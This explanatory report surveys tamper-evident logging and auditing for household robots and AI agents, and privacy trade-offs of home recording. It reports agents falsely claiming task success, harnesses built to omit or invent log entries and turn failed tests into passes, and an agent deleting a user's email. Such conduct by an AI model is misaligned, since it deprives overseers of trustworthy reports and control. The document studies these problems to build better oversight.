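- the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
- the combined hashes of entries 5 to 8, 9 to 16, 17 to 32, and so on, up to entries 513 to 1,024.

That makes ten hashes of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and so on for ten steps. If the final result matches the root that the outside party holds, entry 3 was in the log and nobody has altered it. The daughter could use this proof of inclusion to show a lawyer the entry about the hand without handing over the other 1,023.

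Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. A proof for a million entries would need 20.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for software agents that combines a chain, Merkle trees and anchoring. Each event has eight fields, including the action the model proposed, any human approval, the command that ran and what changed as a result. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

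The recorder links the events in a chain and builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous result and posts the new hash to a public blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers.

The researchers tested the recorder mainly on artificial logs of up to 10,000 events. They edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in the largest log. They also created forks, in which a second version of the log starts the same as the original but then contains different events. The table shows how often each version of the recorder detected the tampering.

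| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the order of events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash.

The perfect scores show that the software works as designed, but they don't measure how well it would resist a skilled attacker. The simulated forger cannot have rebuilt the later hashes after an edit, because a rebuilt chain would have passed. A dishonest provider would rebuild them. The closest test of this was the fork, which only the outside copy exposed.

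Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log of the same events. Most of the extra space went to the more detailed fields, and the chain and trees accounted for only 36 bytes. The researchers also replayed 38 events from real coding agents and found the extra delay was still tiny.

A household robot could manage this overhead with some care. If it wrote ten state entries a second at 512 bytes each, a month of entries would take up 13.3 gigabytes, compared with 5.2 gigabytes for plain 200-byte entries. It could avoid most of the increase by recording each second of readings as one event.

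The detailed fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated attack, a keyword search for safety checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because every hash stays valid when an event never reaches the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that tamper-evident logs in general have this limit.

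### Who could hold the outside copy

The party that holds the hash does not need to see the log, so it learns almost nothing about the home, but it must be independent of anyone who might want to change the record.

| Holder | How the protection could fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's phone | Someone loses the phone or controls its app | Almost nothing |
| Timestamping service | The service backdates a hash | Low |
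| Public transparency log | The operator shows different people different versions | Low |
| Blockchain | The network is unavailable, or the provider delays sending hashes | Higher, but cents or less per hash on a cheap network |

A phone is the easiest place to keep the hash, but the hash should not be stored only in the provider's app, since the provider could replace it in an update. The phone's owner might also be the person who misused the robot. That person could delete the hash, but could not forge a convincing one if the robot adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. Sending the hash to two residents' phones would be safer.

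A timestamping service receives a hash and returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording the decisions of AI agents, starts with an ordinary service and proposes moving to one with official status in the European Union. The official service's timestamps would carry a legal presumption of integrity, which a provider would have to argue against to dispute the record.

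A transparency log is a public Merkle tree whose operator is supposed to only add entries. Certificate Transparency, the best-known example, lets people check the certificates that identify websites. A dishonest operator could still show the daughter one version of the log and a regulator another, and both versions would pass every internal check. *NovaFabric* guards against this by having several independent witnesses sign each new root before anyone accepts it.

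Of the options that Bindschaedler and colleagues compare, only a blockchain does not require the two sides to agree in advance on whom to trust. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, but $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They projected these costs from transactions on a test network, and real fees fluctuate. At the lower price, posting a hash from one robot every hour would cost about $1.65 a month, and posting one every minute would cost about $99. A provider could reduce the cost by combining hashes from thousands of homes in one Merkle tree and posting only the root.

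A blockchain seems unnecessary for most homes. The family's contract with the provider could name a timestamping service, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree on one. A blockchain might be more useful to a visitor whom the robot injures, because the visitor never agreed to the timestamping service.

None of these copies can restore a lost log. If the provider deletes the entries for that afternoon, a hash on the daughter's phone proves that a record existed but not what it contained. So someone other than the provider needs a copy of the log itself, which can be encrypted.

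### After someone takes over the device

A robot cannot send hashes to anyone while it is offline, and an intruder might take control of it during that time. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and protects the entries a machine wrote before an intruder took control.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to detect changes to a machine's log. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to authenticate an entry, hashes the key to make the next one, and destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over a home robot at 2:20 finds only the key for the next entry and cannot work backward to the earlier ones. The intruder can delete the entries from 2:10 but cannot forge replacements, so the trusted computer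 will detect the gap when the robot reconnects.

This method does not protect entries that the robot writes after the takeover. The intruder can make the robot record at 2:33 that its hand was empty, and that false entry will pass every check. Sending the entry's hash to a blockchain would only help show that the entry had not been changed later.

This limit matters especially when the provider is the suspect. The provider writes the robot's software, so it could make the robot record false entries from the day it leaves the factory. Tamper evidence is therefore little use against a company that planned to deceive its customers, but much more useful against one that had no reason to lie until someone was hurt, because by then other people already hold the hashes.

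The trusted computer can also calculate every key, so the provider should not run it. As another safeguard, Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly store each other's latest hashes. A robot and a smart speaker from different companies could do this at home. Anyone trying to hide a change to the robot's log would then have to alter the speaker's log too.

### Erasing content without breaking the chain

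Residents may want to delete a recording of a private conversation, and the law sometimes gives them the right to. If the chain included the recording itself, deleting it would make the log look forged.

*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a way around this. Its system, aiAuthZ, checks an AI agent's actions against rules set by the agent's owner and logs each decision. It encrypts sensitive content and calculates the chain from a hash of that content, along with details such as the decision. To erase the content, aiAuthZ clears the encrypted data but keeps the row in the log, then adds an entry to the chain recording the erasure.

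A household robot could treat a sound clip from 2:33 in the same way. After the provider erased the clip, the log would still contain its hash and the chain would remain valid. Nobody could recover the sound from the log, but if the daughter had saved a copy, anyone could check it against the hash. An investigator could also see when the provider erased the clip, and an erasure the day after she complained would be suspicious.

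A hash can reveal very short content, even after the device erases that content. A four-digit door code has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. To prevent this, the device can add a long random number to the content before hashing it, and erase that number along with the content.

Another method is to destroy the key that decrypts the content. In the Agent Flight Recorder, destroying the key for one event leaves its content recoverable, because the recorder can derive that key again from the key for the whole batch of 100 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys would satisfy European data-protection law.

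### Opening only some of the entries

Separate keys also allow selective disclosure, in which chosen entries of an encrypted record can be opened while the rest stay unreadable. The Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from a master key, and a key for each event from its batch key. The derivation works in only one direction, so a person with the key to one event cannot use it to find any other key.

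An investigator looking into the bruise might receive the keys for the entries between 2:31 and 2:34. She would decrypt those entries, hash their contents and check the results against the anchored root. A conversation in the bedroom at 2:15 would stay unreadable, but she could still see that something happened then because the recorder leaves each event's time and tool name in plain text.

The party that chooses which entries to open could choose only the favorable ones. The closed entries do at least remain visible in the sequence, so the investigator would know that there was an entry for 2:33 and could ask for its key. If a court demanded the batch key instead, whoever received it could open all 100 events. (Who should hold the keys is a separate question.)

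Schneier and Kelsey had already proposed one key per entry in the 1990s. In their version, the key also depends on the type of entry, so a reviewer could be allowed to open movement records but not sound records. A reviewer who claimed that a sound entry was a movement record would receive a key that didn't open it.

### A log on the user's own computer

When an AI agent runs on a personal computer, there may be no provider keeping a log. Zhang argues that people should have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware, and built a program, PunkGo, to provide one.

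Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks permissions and adds the permitted actions to a Merkle tree. In one test, Zhang recorded five actions and then changed the third directly in the database, much as in the household example. The changed entry no longer matched its stored hash, and its proof of inclusion failed. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second on a desktop computer, far more than a personal agent is likely to need.

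PunkGo protects the log from the agents, but not from a person with full control of the computer, who could stop the program and rebuild the whole tree. PunkGo can export signed roots for someone else to keep, but Zhang has not yet built the system for anchoring them outside the computer. In a shared household, the person with the administrator password could therefore rewrite the record of what the agent did to everyone else's files.

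The program also records what an agent reports having done, without checking whether the report is true. By default, PunkGo does not record actions it refuses, so a resident would not learn from the log that an agent had repeatedly tried to open forbidden files.

### Chained records for robots

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, designed a log for robots that does include refusals. Their system compares each action a robot's AI model proposes with a mission that an authorized person has signed. It then records its decision in a chain:

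*L*ᵢ = H(*L*ᵢ₋₁, mission, *i*, action, state, time, decision, evidence)

Here *L*ᵢ is the hash of decision *i*. The evidence includes the reason for the decision, the version of the mission and the source of the information behind the action. If a robot tried to enter a bedroom because it had misread a note on the door, an investigator could see the attempt and the source of the mistake.

Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that a hash chain alone does not stop someone from replacing the entire log, so AuthGuard-R periodically signs the latest hash or sends it to a separate service. They suggest that a high-risk robot could do this after every privileged action. A household robot could send a hash whenever a remote operator connects or its hand touches a person, although it would have to recognize the touch.

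*Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed using a blockchain to protect the logs in a robot's black box.

None of the developers of the Agent Flight Recorder, aiAuthZ, PunkGo and AuthGuard-R tested their system on a physical robot. Kodathala came closest to a real household system by running aiAuthZ alongside OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's email. AuthGuard-R is meant for robots, but its developers tested it with a software prototype that handled descriptions of actions and have not yet tried it in a full robot simulator.

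A physical robot would bring problems that these tests did not cover. For example, its battery could die while it was writing an entry, and the early version of *Traceable World State* does not handle recovery from an interrupted write. The log would then end with a damaged or missing entry, and the family would have to work out whether the battery had died or someone had removed the last few seconds of the record.

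## How can anyone tell what the record leaves out?

Hash checks cannot show that a robot's software left an event out of its log or recorded one that never happened, and either can be accidental.

Tests of AI agents that control robot arms show that an honest record can easily be false. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card, and let them declare when they had finished. The agents claimed the task was complete in 82.1 percent of failed attempts in one group of runs and 70.9 percent in another. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a simulator wrongly claimed success on 24 to 39 percent of all the subtasks they attempted. The problem was smaller in *CodeActionBench* (2026), where three agents falsely claimed success on 15 to 34 percent of their failed attempts.

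A household robot's log could likewise record "dishes finished" based on an agent's own report. If the report were wrong, the daughter would find out by looking at the plates, but most of what a robot does leaves nothing so easy to check.

### A robot told to stay out of the bedroom

Suppose the daughter tells her mother's robot never to enter the bedroom. At the end of March, the provider assures her it never did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Zhao and colleagues, analyzes what it would take to check such a statement. Its example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends.

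A claim is auditable if, before anyone reaches a verdict, the parties agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The parties must also be able to obtain the records. "Our robot respects your privacy" fails this test. "No part of the robot crossed the bedroom doorway between March 1 and March 31" could pass if the provider also names the records needed to check it.

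An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show a violation. It is supported if every recorded action followed the policy and there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. The table applies these verdicts to the bedroom rule.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
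| The app shows the bedroom as a no-go zone | Undecidable | A setting does not show where the robot went |
| The robot's log contains no visit to the bedroom | Undecidable | The robot may have gone in without recording it |
| The robot's log contains a visit on March 6 | Contradicted | One visit breaks the rule |
| A door sensor shows the bedroom door opening while the log places the robot in the kitchen | Undecidable | The mother may have opened the door |
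| Another company's camera covers the only doorway, worked all month and never shows the robot | Supported | Any visit would have appeared |
| The same camera lost an hour of footage | Undecidable | The robot may have gone in during that hour |

The second row is the most important for home devices. Its proof compares two versions of March. In one, the robot stays out of the bedroom all month. In the other, it goes in once, on March 6, and doesn't log the visit. The logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the robot went in, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it stayed out, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

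A hash chain does not change this, because the hashes are also identical in both versions. In the email example, the agent's signed log passes verification but may be incomplete, because it lists three emails with attachments while the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account.

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One authenticated record of a visit to the bedroom contradicts the provider's statement, even if every other record from March is lost. The email claim was slightly harder to refute because the firm's policy allowed emails that a person had approved. To show a violation, the auditor needed a delivered email and a complete list of approvals that did not include it.

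The daughter would face the same difficulty if she had told the robot to enter only with her permission. A note in the robot's log that she tapped "yes" would not be enough to show that she gave permission, because the robot wrote the note. She would need a record of permissions that neither the robot nor its provider controls.

Zhao and colleagues make two assumptions that may fail in a home. The first is that independent recorders are accurate, although a cheap camera can have the wrong time. The second is that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. A relative who hurt the mother while using the robot might well want to add a false entry to its log. The researchers constructed their email case for teaching and have not tested the method on real audits.

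### What coding agents left out

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem on working software. They studied coding agents, which write and repair computer programs. Each agent runs inside a harness, a program that passes messages between the AI model and the computer and also writes the log.

The researchers had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that the software could only add to, but nothing else wrote to that log. The other thirteen kept no such log. A model from another company also found no framework with a record that could be checked independently.

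They then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Some logs had unplanned gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Of 365 logs that the researchers had not altered, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

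A careful reader might still notice that something was wrong. To measure this, the researchers made one change to each of 115 logs and showed the altered and original versions separately to three AI models and a panel of people. The readers often missed the change or suspected an honest log:

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Original logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
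| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, largely because it flagged logs so readily. The researchers had made the changes carefully, so clumsier ones would be easier to spot. Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

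Keeping a second record was the method that worked. A separate process, outside the harness's control, recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that started and the files that changed. Comparing this record with the log exposed events missing from the log and log entries that had been invented or changed.

Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for this comparison before running it on 84 new logs and 66 altered copies. It detected 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. It also found tool calls missing from 15 of the originals, but these findings were correct because SWE-agent had dropped the calls.

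The comparison did worse in an earlier test. It caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 original logs under the exemptions the researchers had listed beforehand. After reading the logs, they added exemptions that reduced the false alarms from 37 to one. A provider that adopted this method would therefore need to fit the rules to its own log format before it could trust the alarms.

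### From a sandbox to a kitchen

These detection rates do not apply to household robots. A coding agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, can act only through channels that the researchers were watching, but a robot can touch someone's forearm without using any monitored channel. The two-worlds argument still applies to robots because it depends on who wrote the log, not on the kind of machine the log describes.

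One Hearsay experiment is especially relevant to robots. In 14 runs, the researchers set the harness to change any failed test result to a pass before the model or the log received it. The outside record of messages then contained the same false result. But the outside process had also saved the exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

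If a robot's recorder stored only the messages to and from the AI model, the record could be wrong in the same way, because every message might repeat an error by the vision software. The recorder should also store readings from the force sensor in the robot's hand, received through a circuit that the robot's main software cannot alter.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording groups of AI agents, makes some omissions visible by numbering the entries on each channel. If a recorder beside a robot's arm numbers every motor command and the log contains commands 56 and 58 but not 57, an investigator knows that one is missing. This works only on channels that have a recorder. If a loose joint caused an injury, the command log might show nothing unusual.

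A second record is also of little use if the same company controls both. The company that supplied the AI model in the 84 Hearsay runs kept its own copies of all 708 calls to the model. An agent's operator could not have changed those copies, and they matched the ledger exactly. If a robot's maker also runs the AI model and stores the log, the family has no outside party to ask for a separate copy.

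An outside party is easier to find for a private assistant on a computer, because much of what it does goes through other companies' services. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what the agent asked it to do, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and post it to a public log. If Summer Yue's email service had issued such receipts, she could have counted the deletions without relying on the agent that made them.

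Figuera acknowledges that an action involving no outside service produces no receipt. A household robot would leave a receipt when it used a smart lock to open the front door, but not when it gripped someone's arm. Figuera also acknowledges that a service could collude with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

### Independent records in a home

An independent record is an account of the same events written by something the audited system does not control. Many homes already contain several possible sources of such a record, though their makers designed them for other purposes.

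| Record | What it can help confirm | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Router traffic | When a device sent data, how much, and to which server | Usually what the data was, or anything sent over a mobile connection |
| Door sensor | When a door opened or closed | Who or what moved it |
| Appliance log | When the dishwasher ran | Who loaded it, or whether a glass broke |
| Energy meter or smart plug | When an appliance or a robot's charger drew power | What the robot did away from its charger |
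| Provider's server | When an operator connected, and from which account | Anything the provider chose not to record |

Whether a record is independent depends on the dispute. A lock company's server log is independent of the robot that opened the door, but the robot maker's server log is not. If a relative controls the robot, the router and the door sensors, none of those devices' records is independent of that relative.

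In the case of the bruised forearm, a surge of data to the provider between 2:31 and 2:34 would support the log's entry about an operator. If the log showed no operator session, the surge would be a reason to ask the provider for its connection records. A smart plug could show that the robot was on its charger at 2:33, which would cast doubt on any entry that placed it beside the mother. None of the records in the table would show how hard the hand closed. The clocks also have to agree, because a router that runs four minutes fast would timestamp the surge after the injury.

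In *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes*, Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) measured how well ordinary sensors can check what smart devices report. They put 48 sensors in a four-person office and recorded 22 types of event over two weeks. For example, a closing door changes a room's light and air pressure, and a kettle affects the power supply, temperature and humidity. Their software learned these patterns and used them to check each reported event.

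For 15 of the 22 event types, it caught more than 99.9 percent of invented events without a false alarm. During the experiment, a window shade got stuck and acknowledged commands it did not carry out. Sensors that detect movement or light could expose this kind of unintentional false report.

Hidden events were harder to catch than invented ones. *Haunted house* (2022), a later paper with the same numbers of sensors and event types, reports that the software could catch most hidden events without false alarms for only 11 of the 22 types. The software can check a report that a door opened by examining a single moment, but to find an unreported opening it has to search the whole day for a pattern that a gust of wind might also produce.

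The office contained no household robot, and no published study seems to compare a robot's log with other sensors in the same home. The closest is *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which describes robots that use smart-home data to check their assumptions before acting. The paper supplied that data as text and did not connect the robots to real home sensors. Comparing a robot's log with other sensors is therefore plausible, but nobody knows how many omissions it would catch. More sensors would also record more of the residents' lives.

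### What network traffic shows

For years, researchers have used network traffic to check home devices. In April 2019, Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues released *IoT Inspector*, a free program that let people watch the connections of their own devices. It attracted 4,322 users and gathered data on 44,956 devices. The program recorded which servers a device contacted, when, and how many bytes it sent or received in each five-second period, but it did not save the contents of the messages.

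Even this limited record showed that smart televisions from 14 of the 19 makers in the data contacted advertising or tracking services, at about 350 different internet domains. Most owners could not have known this. The record listed the destinations but not what the televisions had reported about their viewers.

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether a provider's log was complete. The researchers played 134 hours of television to seven smart speakers and looked for times when the speakers woke up although nobody had said the wake word. They compared three records: video of the speakers' lights, the traffic through a router, and the list of recordings that Amazon and Google showed their customers.

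The camera and the companies' lists agreed on 96.4 to 99.3 percent of the false activations, depending on the speaker. But the camera recorded four that were missing from the lists, and network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent sound during three of them. The researchers could not tell whether the lists were incomplete or the companies had received sound without storing it, but they considered such cases too rare to suggest a serious risk of secret recording.

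*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes a similar test with light sensors on 11 speakers. It notes that some companies' logs left out times when a speaker woke up locally, and that customers could not see other companies' logs. A customer who relied on an incomplete log might never learn how often the speaker began listening by mistake.

The speakers encrypted all their activation traffic, so Dubois and colleagues had to infer from its volume when a speaker was sending sound. An idle Echo Dot never sent more than 8.9 kilobytes a second to the relevant server, while every test question produced a peak of at least 15.5. The researchers set the threshold for detecting an activation halfway between, at about 12.2. The method failed for Apple's HomePod, which sometimes sent 145.9 kilobytes a second when idle but as little as 6.9 at the peak of a real request.

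A household robot might be more like the HomePod, because it could upload maps, software reports and training data at any time. The amount of data sent could still rule some things out. Three minutes of video at 4 megabits a second takes up 90 megabytes, so if only 2 megabytes left through the router during an operator's session, the robot did not send that video live over the home network. An upload of 90 megabytes might be video or something else.

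Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined what three consumer robots collected. They studied the robots' files, settings and online services as well as their network traffic, which gave them far more detail than a family could get from a router. A Hookii lawnmower sent its GPS position every 30 seconds. It also stored camera images and 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the property. Its owner had no apparent way to agree to the data collection or refuse it.

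A powered exoskeleton from Hypershell that assists walking collected step counts and walking patterns. The data format for a HOBOT window-cleaning robot included its position, its weekly schedule and the dimensions of a floor plan. The robot connected to the internet through an app on its owner's phone, so a router would have shown the phone as the sender.

The lawnmower had its own mobile connection, which bypassed the home network, and the owner could not turn it off with any documented setting. 1X's NEO also has a mobile data connection. Even if the home router records no traffic from such a robot, the robot may still have sent data. To find out, a family would need the mobile carrier's records, but the carrier's customer is probably the provider rather than the family.

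## How can a home be recorded without exposing the people in it?

A second camera in the kitchen might show what a robot left out of its log, but it would also film everyone who eats there. Footage can harm the people in it even when the device works as its maker intended.

### One video in two courts

A married couple in Taiwan spent weekends at a holiday home the wife owned in Taoyuan. In *「小王前脫光擁抱」被掃地機器人錄下 人妻反控老公偷拍勝訴*, the reporter 沈 (2026) writes that the husband became suspicious in the fall of 2023. He visited the house while she was abroad and found another man's toothbrush. Footage from the building's garage showed a man he did not know driving her there. In December, the robot vacuum in the house filmed his wife embracing the man, changing clothes in front of him and walking around naked.

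Accounts differ on how the husband got this footage. According to 沈's summary of the civil case, the husband looked through the vacuum's stored records and found scenes from three dates. According to TechSpot's *Man uses robot vacuum to catch cheating wife, wins $16,000 affair case* (2026), he switched on the vacuum from his phone to talk to his wife, accidentally saw the two of them on the live video and decided to record it.

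He sued his wife and the man for NT$2 million, and the court awarded him NT$500,000, or about $16,000. His wife then accused him of secretly filming her. In August 2026, news outlets reported that the Taoyuan District Court had convicted him of recording sexual images without cause and sentenced him to five months, with a right to appeal.

The prison term and the NT$150,000 fine that English-language reports list as separate punishments are probably the same one. 魏 (2026), in *掃地機器人抓姦，罰15萬貴嗎？*, explains that he may pay NT$1,000 a day instead of serving the sentence. For a five-month sentence, at 30 days a month, that comes to exactly NT$150,000.

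According to 三立新聞網's *妻脫光光見小王！「掃地機器人」變目擊者 尪獲賠50萬「1舉動」遭判刑* (2026), the criminal court accepted that people may gather evidence to protect their rights, but only by proportionate means. The husband had a fairly good defense. His wife had bought the vacuum herself, and it was in the living room, not a bedroom or bathroom. It gave a spoken notice and showed a light when it started up and when it recorded. Two civil courts had also found that he needed the footage to prove his case. But the criminal court found that the app let him watch without recording, and that he had pressed an extra button to record after he saw the stranger. It also found that his wife might not have heard the notice, and that hearing it would not have meant she agreed to let him film her naked.

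A lawyer whom 魏 interviewed says people often misunderstand the difference between civil and criminal rulings. A civil court decides whether it can use the evidence, while a criminal court decides whether to punish someone for how they obtained it. Fradella and colleagues consider both rulings defensible.

Another country's courts might decide differently, but the case exposes a weakness in two common protections. The vacuum had a recording light, and it did not protect the wife. She also owned the device, so a rule that lets the owner decide what it records would have helped her only if it had applied to her husband's phone as well. (Partners' abuse of shared access raises wider questions about who should control a record.)

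### Police requests and leftover recordings

Recordings can also reach the police. In 2015 a man died in a hot tub belonging to his friend James Bates, in Arkansas. Prosecutors accused Bates of murder and sought recordings from his Amazon Echo, as Fradella and colleagues recount. Amazon fought the warrant, arguing that what people say to a speaker deserves constitutional protection. In 2017 Bates agreed to release the recordings, so no court had to rule on that argument. Prosecutors dropped the charge later that year because the evidence supported more than one reasonable explanation.

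Unlike Bates, some owners of Ring cameras had no say in what happened to their recordings. In July 2022 Amazon told US Senator Edward Markey that it had given Ring footage to police 11 times that year without the owners' permission, because it judged each case an emergency.

A recording can also exist when the camera's owner has good reason to think it does not. Nancy Guthrie, 84, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, in February 2026. She had a Google Nest doorbell camera but did not pay to store its video, and investigators at first said they had no footage. The FBI then released images of a masked person at her door, which it said had come from leftover data in the company's systems. The images were welcome in this case, but other customers without a storage plan could reasonably have assumed that nobody could retrieve video of their visitors.

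A promise to delete data protects residents only if the provider honors it. The FTC said Amazon broke such a promise with transcripts of children talking to Alexa.

### What residents want

For *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (2024), Windl and colleagues surveyed 90 people online and found that privacy concerns rose with a robot's ability to move around and handle objects. They then asked 1,720 people to judge ways for a robot to show whether its camera, microphone or internet connection was on.

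In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 American adults by video call in March and April 2024. All owned a smart home device and had used a chatbot. The researchers described a robot that combined the features of five models sold on Amazon, and asked participants how they would feel about buying it for themselves, a child, an older relative or a whole household.

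Most of the 19 participants had little or no concern about having a robot themselves, but most worried about giving one to a child. One woman feared that its camera would catch her daughter getting changed. Most were comfortable buying one for an elderly relative, and one man thought it would be "a really good watchdog" for his mother. No participant was over 64, so the study shows what adult children might accept on behalf of a parent, who could feel differently about being watched.

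Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whole households together in *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me*. In July and August 2025, 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 American households, came to a laboratory furnished as a living room. They met a wheeled robot called Temi, which a researcher in the room steered openly. The participants marked on their own floor plans where the robot could go, discussed invented situations and proposed features to protect their privacy.

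Only a few of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed mentioned the robot's mobility as a concern, whereas everyone in the later study worried about it. The samples are small and the questions differed, but a plausible explanation is that Bell's interviewees only heard a robot described, while people in the later study had one rolling toward them. If so, buyers who have only read a product page may underestimate how much a moving camera will bother them.

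Almost every household in the study by Li and colleagues wanted physical controls such as an off button, a lens cover or removable storage. Most participants wanted to keep their data at home or on a server the manufacturer could not access. Participants also worried about one another. One woman asked how anyone would know whether a roommate had left the robot recording to "listen to what [roommate] did during the day".

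Some of their proposals would help an investigator. They suggested that the robot keep a log of who opened its data and notify people when someone else was using its camera. Such a notification could have helped the wife in Taiwan. Other proposals would destroy evidence. Households wanted to review and delete recordings themselves, perhaps every night, which would let a relative who had used the robot to hurt someone erase the video before anyone else saw it. Some wanted a privacy mode in which the robot kept working but recorded nothing. If it bruised someone while in that mode, the family would have no record of it.

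Some participants did not think the effort was worthwhile. One said that repeatedly telling a robot what not to collect was too much. Another said that buying such a robot would mean accepting the risks, and that the company could have the data.

### Guests, children and care workers

A visitor has no account, has not agreed to anything and may not notice the robot. About half of the households in the study by Li and colleagues wanted to restrict what guests could do with it. Several proposed a guest mode, but they disagreed about whether the robot should stay inactive in that mode or only reveal less. Some were uncomfortable recording guests at all, and would unplug the robot or ask each visitor first.

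If guest mode relies on face recognition, the robot has to examine a visitor's face before it can decide not to record it. The safest version of guest mode would also stop the robot's arms, because if the robot kept working without recording, an injured visitor would have less evidence than an injured resident.

Children have little say over a device their parents buy. Six of the eight households with children discussed parental controls, and parents of older children wanted to be able to review their child's conversations with the robot. Reviewing them could reveal unsafe answers like those the talking bear Kumma gave, but a teenager who knows a parent will read the conversation may not ask for help. One mother suggested sending the robot into her children's rooms to check on them. Her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother began to wonder which of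 them should have the final say.

Care workers do their jobs in residents' bedrooms, so a robot that films its surroundings may record their entire shift, and they could lose their jobs for objecting. The footage could also clear a care worker whom a confused resident wrongly accuses. Neither study asked guests or care workers how they felt about being recorded in someone else's home.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that asking for consent once is rarely enough in care settings, because staff rotate, relatives visit and residents' understanding changes. A woman who agreed to a camera in January may have forgotten by June that it is there. Someone would have to ask her again, and decide what to do if she can no longer answer.

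### What each safeguard costs an investigator

For aged care, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that a device sense only what it needs, process the data locally where possible and turn it into events, such as a suspected fall. The device should share those events only with people the resident has agreed to, and delete the underlying data on a clear schedule. They also recommend blurring, visible indicators and limits on what each carer can see. These measures protect the resident, but most of them also remove information that an investigator might need. The case of the daughter whose mother has a bruised forearm can be used to test this trade-off.

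**Sensing less** is the most reliable protection, because nobody can leak, steal or demand a recording that never existed. It also prevents some misbehavior, because a robot without a camera cannot film the letters on a desk. Designers can limit a depth camera, which measures shapes and distances, to the area around a bed or doorway. Its images could still show a robot's hand closing on an arm. But without a microphone, the daughter could not tell whether her mother had told the robot to let go, or whether a remote operator had threatened her.

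**Processing on the device** keeps raw sound and pictures from the provider. Simple software can check the audio for a shout, breaking glass or repeated coughing without transcribing speech. An entry reading "glass breaking, 2:32" would help the daughter a great deal by showing that the glass broke a minute before the robot's hand closed. But if the software mistook her mother's cry for the television and then discarded the sound, nobody could check the classification.

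**Keeping events and deleting video** exposes even less. In the scheme for aged care, an event sent to a clinician can consist of a time, a severity level and a short reason. The robot might record "2:33, contact with person, moderate force". That would show that it touched her mother, but not whether it grabbed her for no reason or caught her as she fell. Detailed readings from the robot's hand would narrow the possibilities, but only a picture or a witness is likely to show whether she was already falling.

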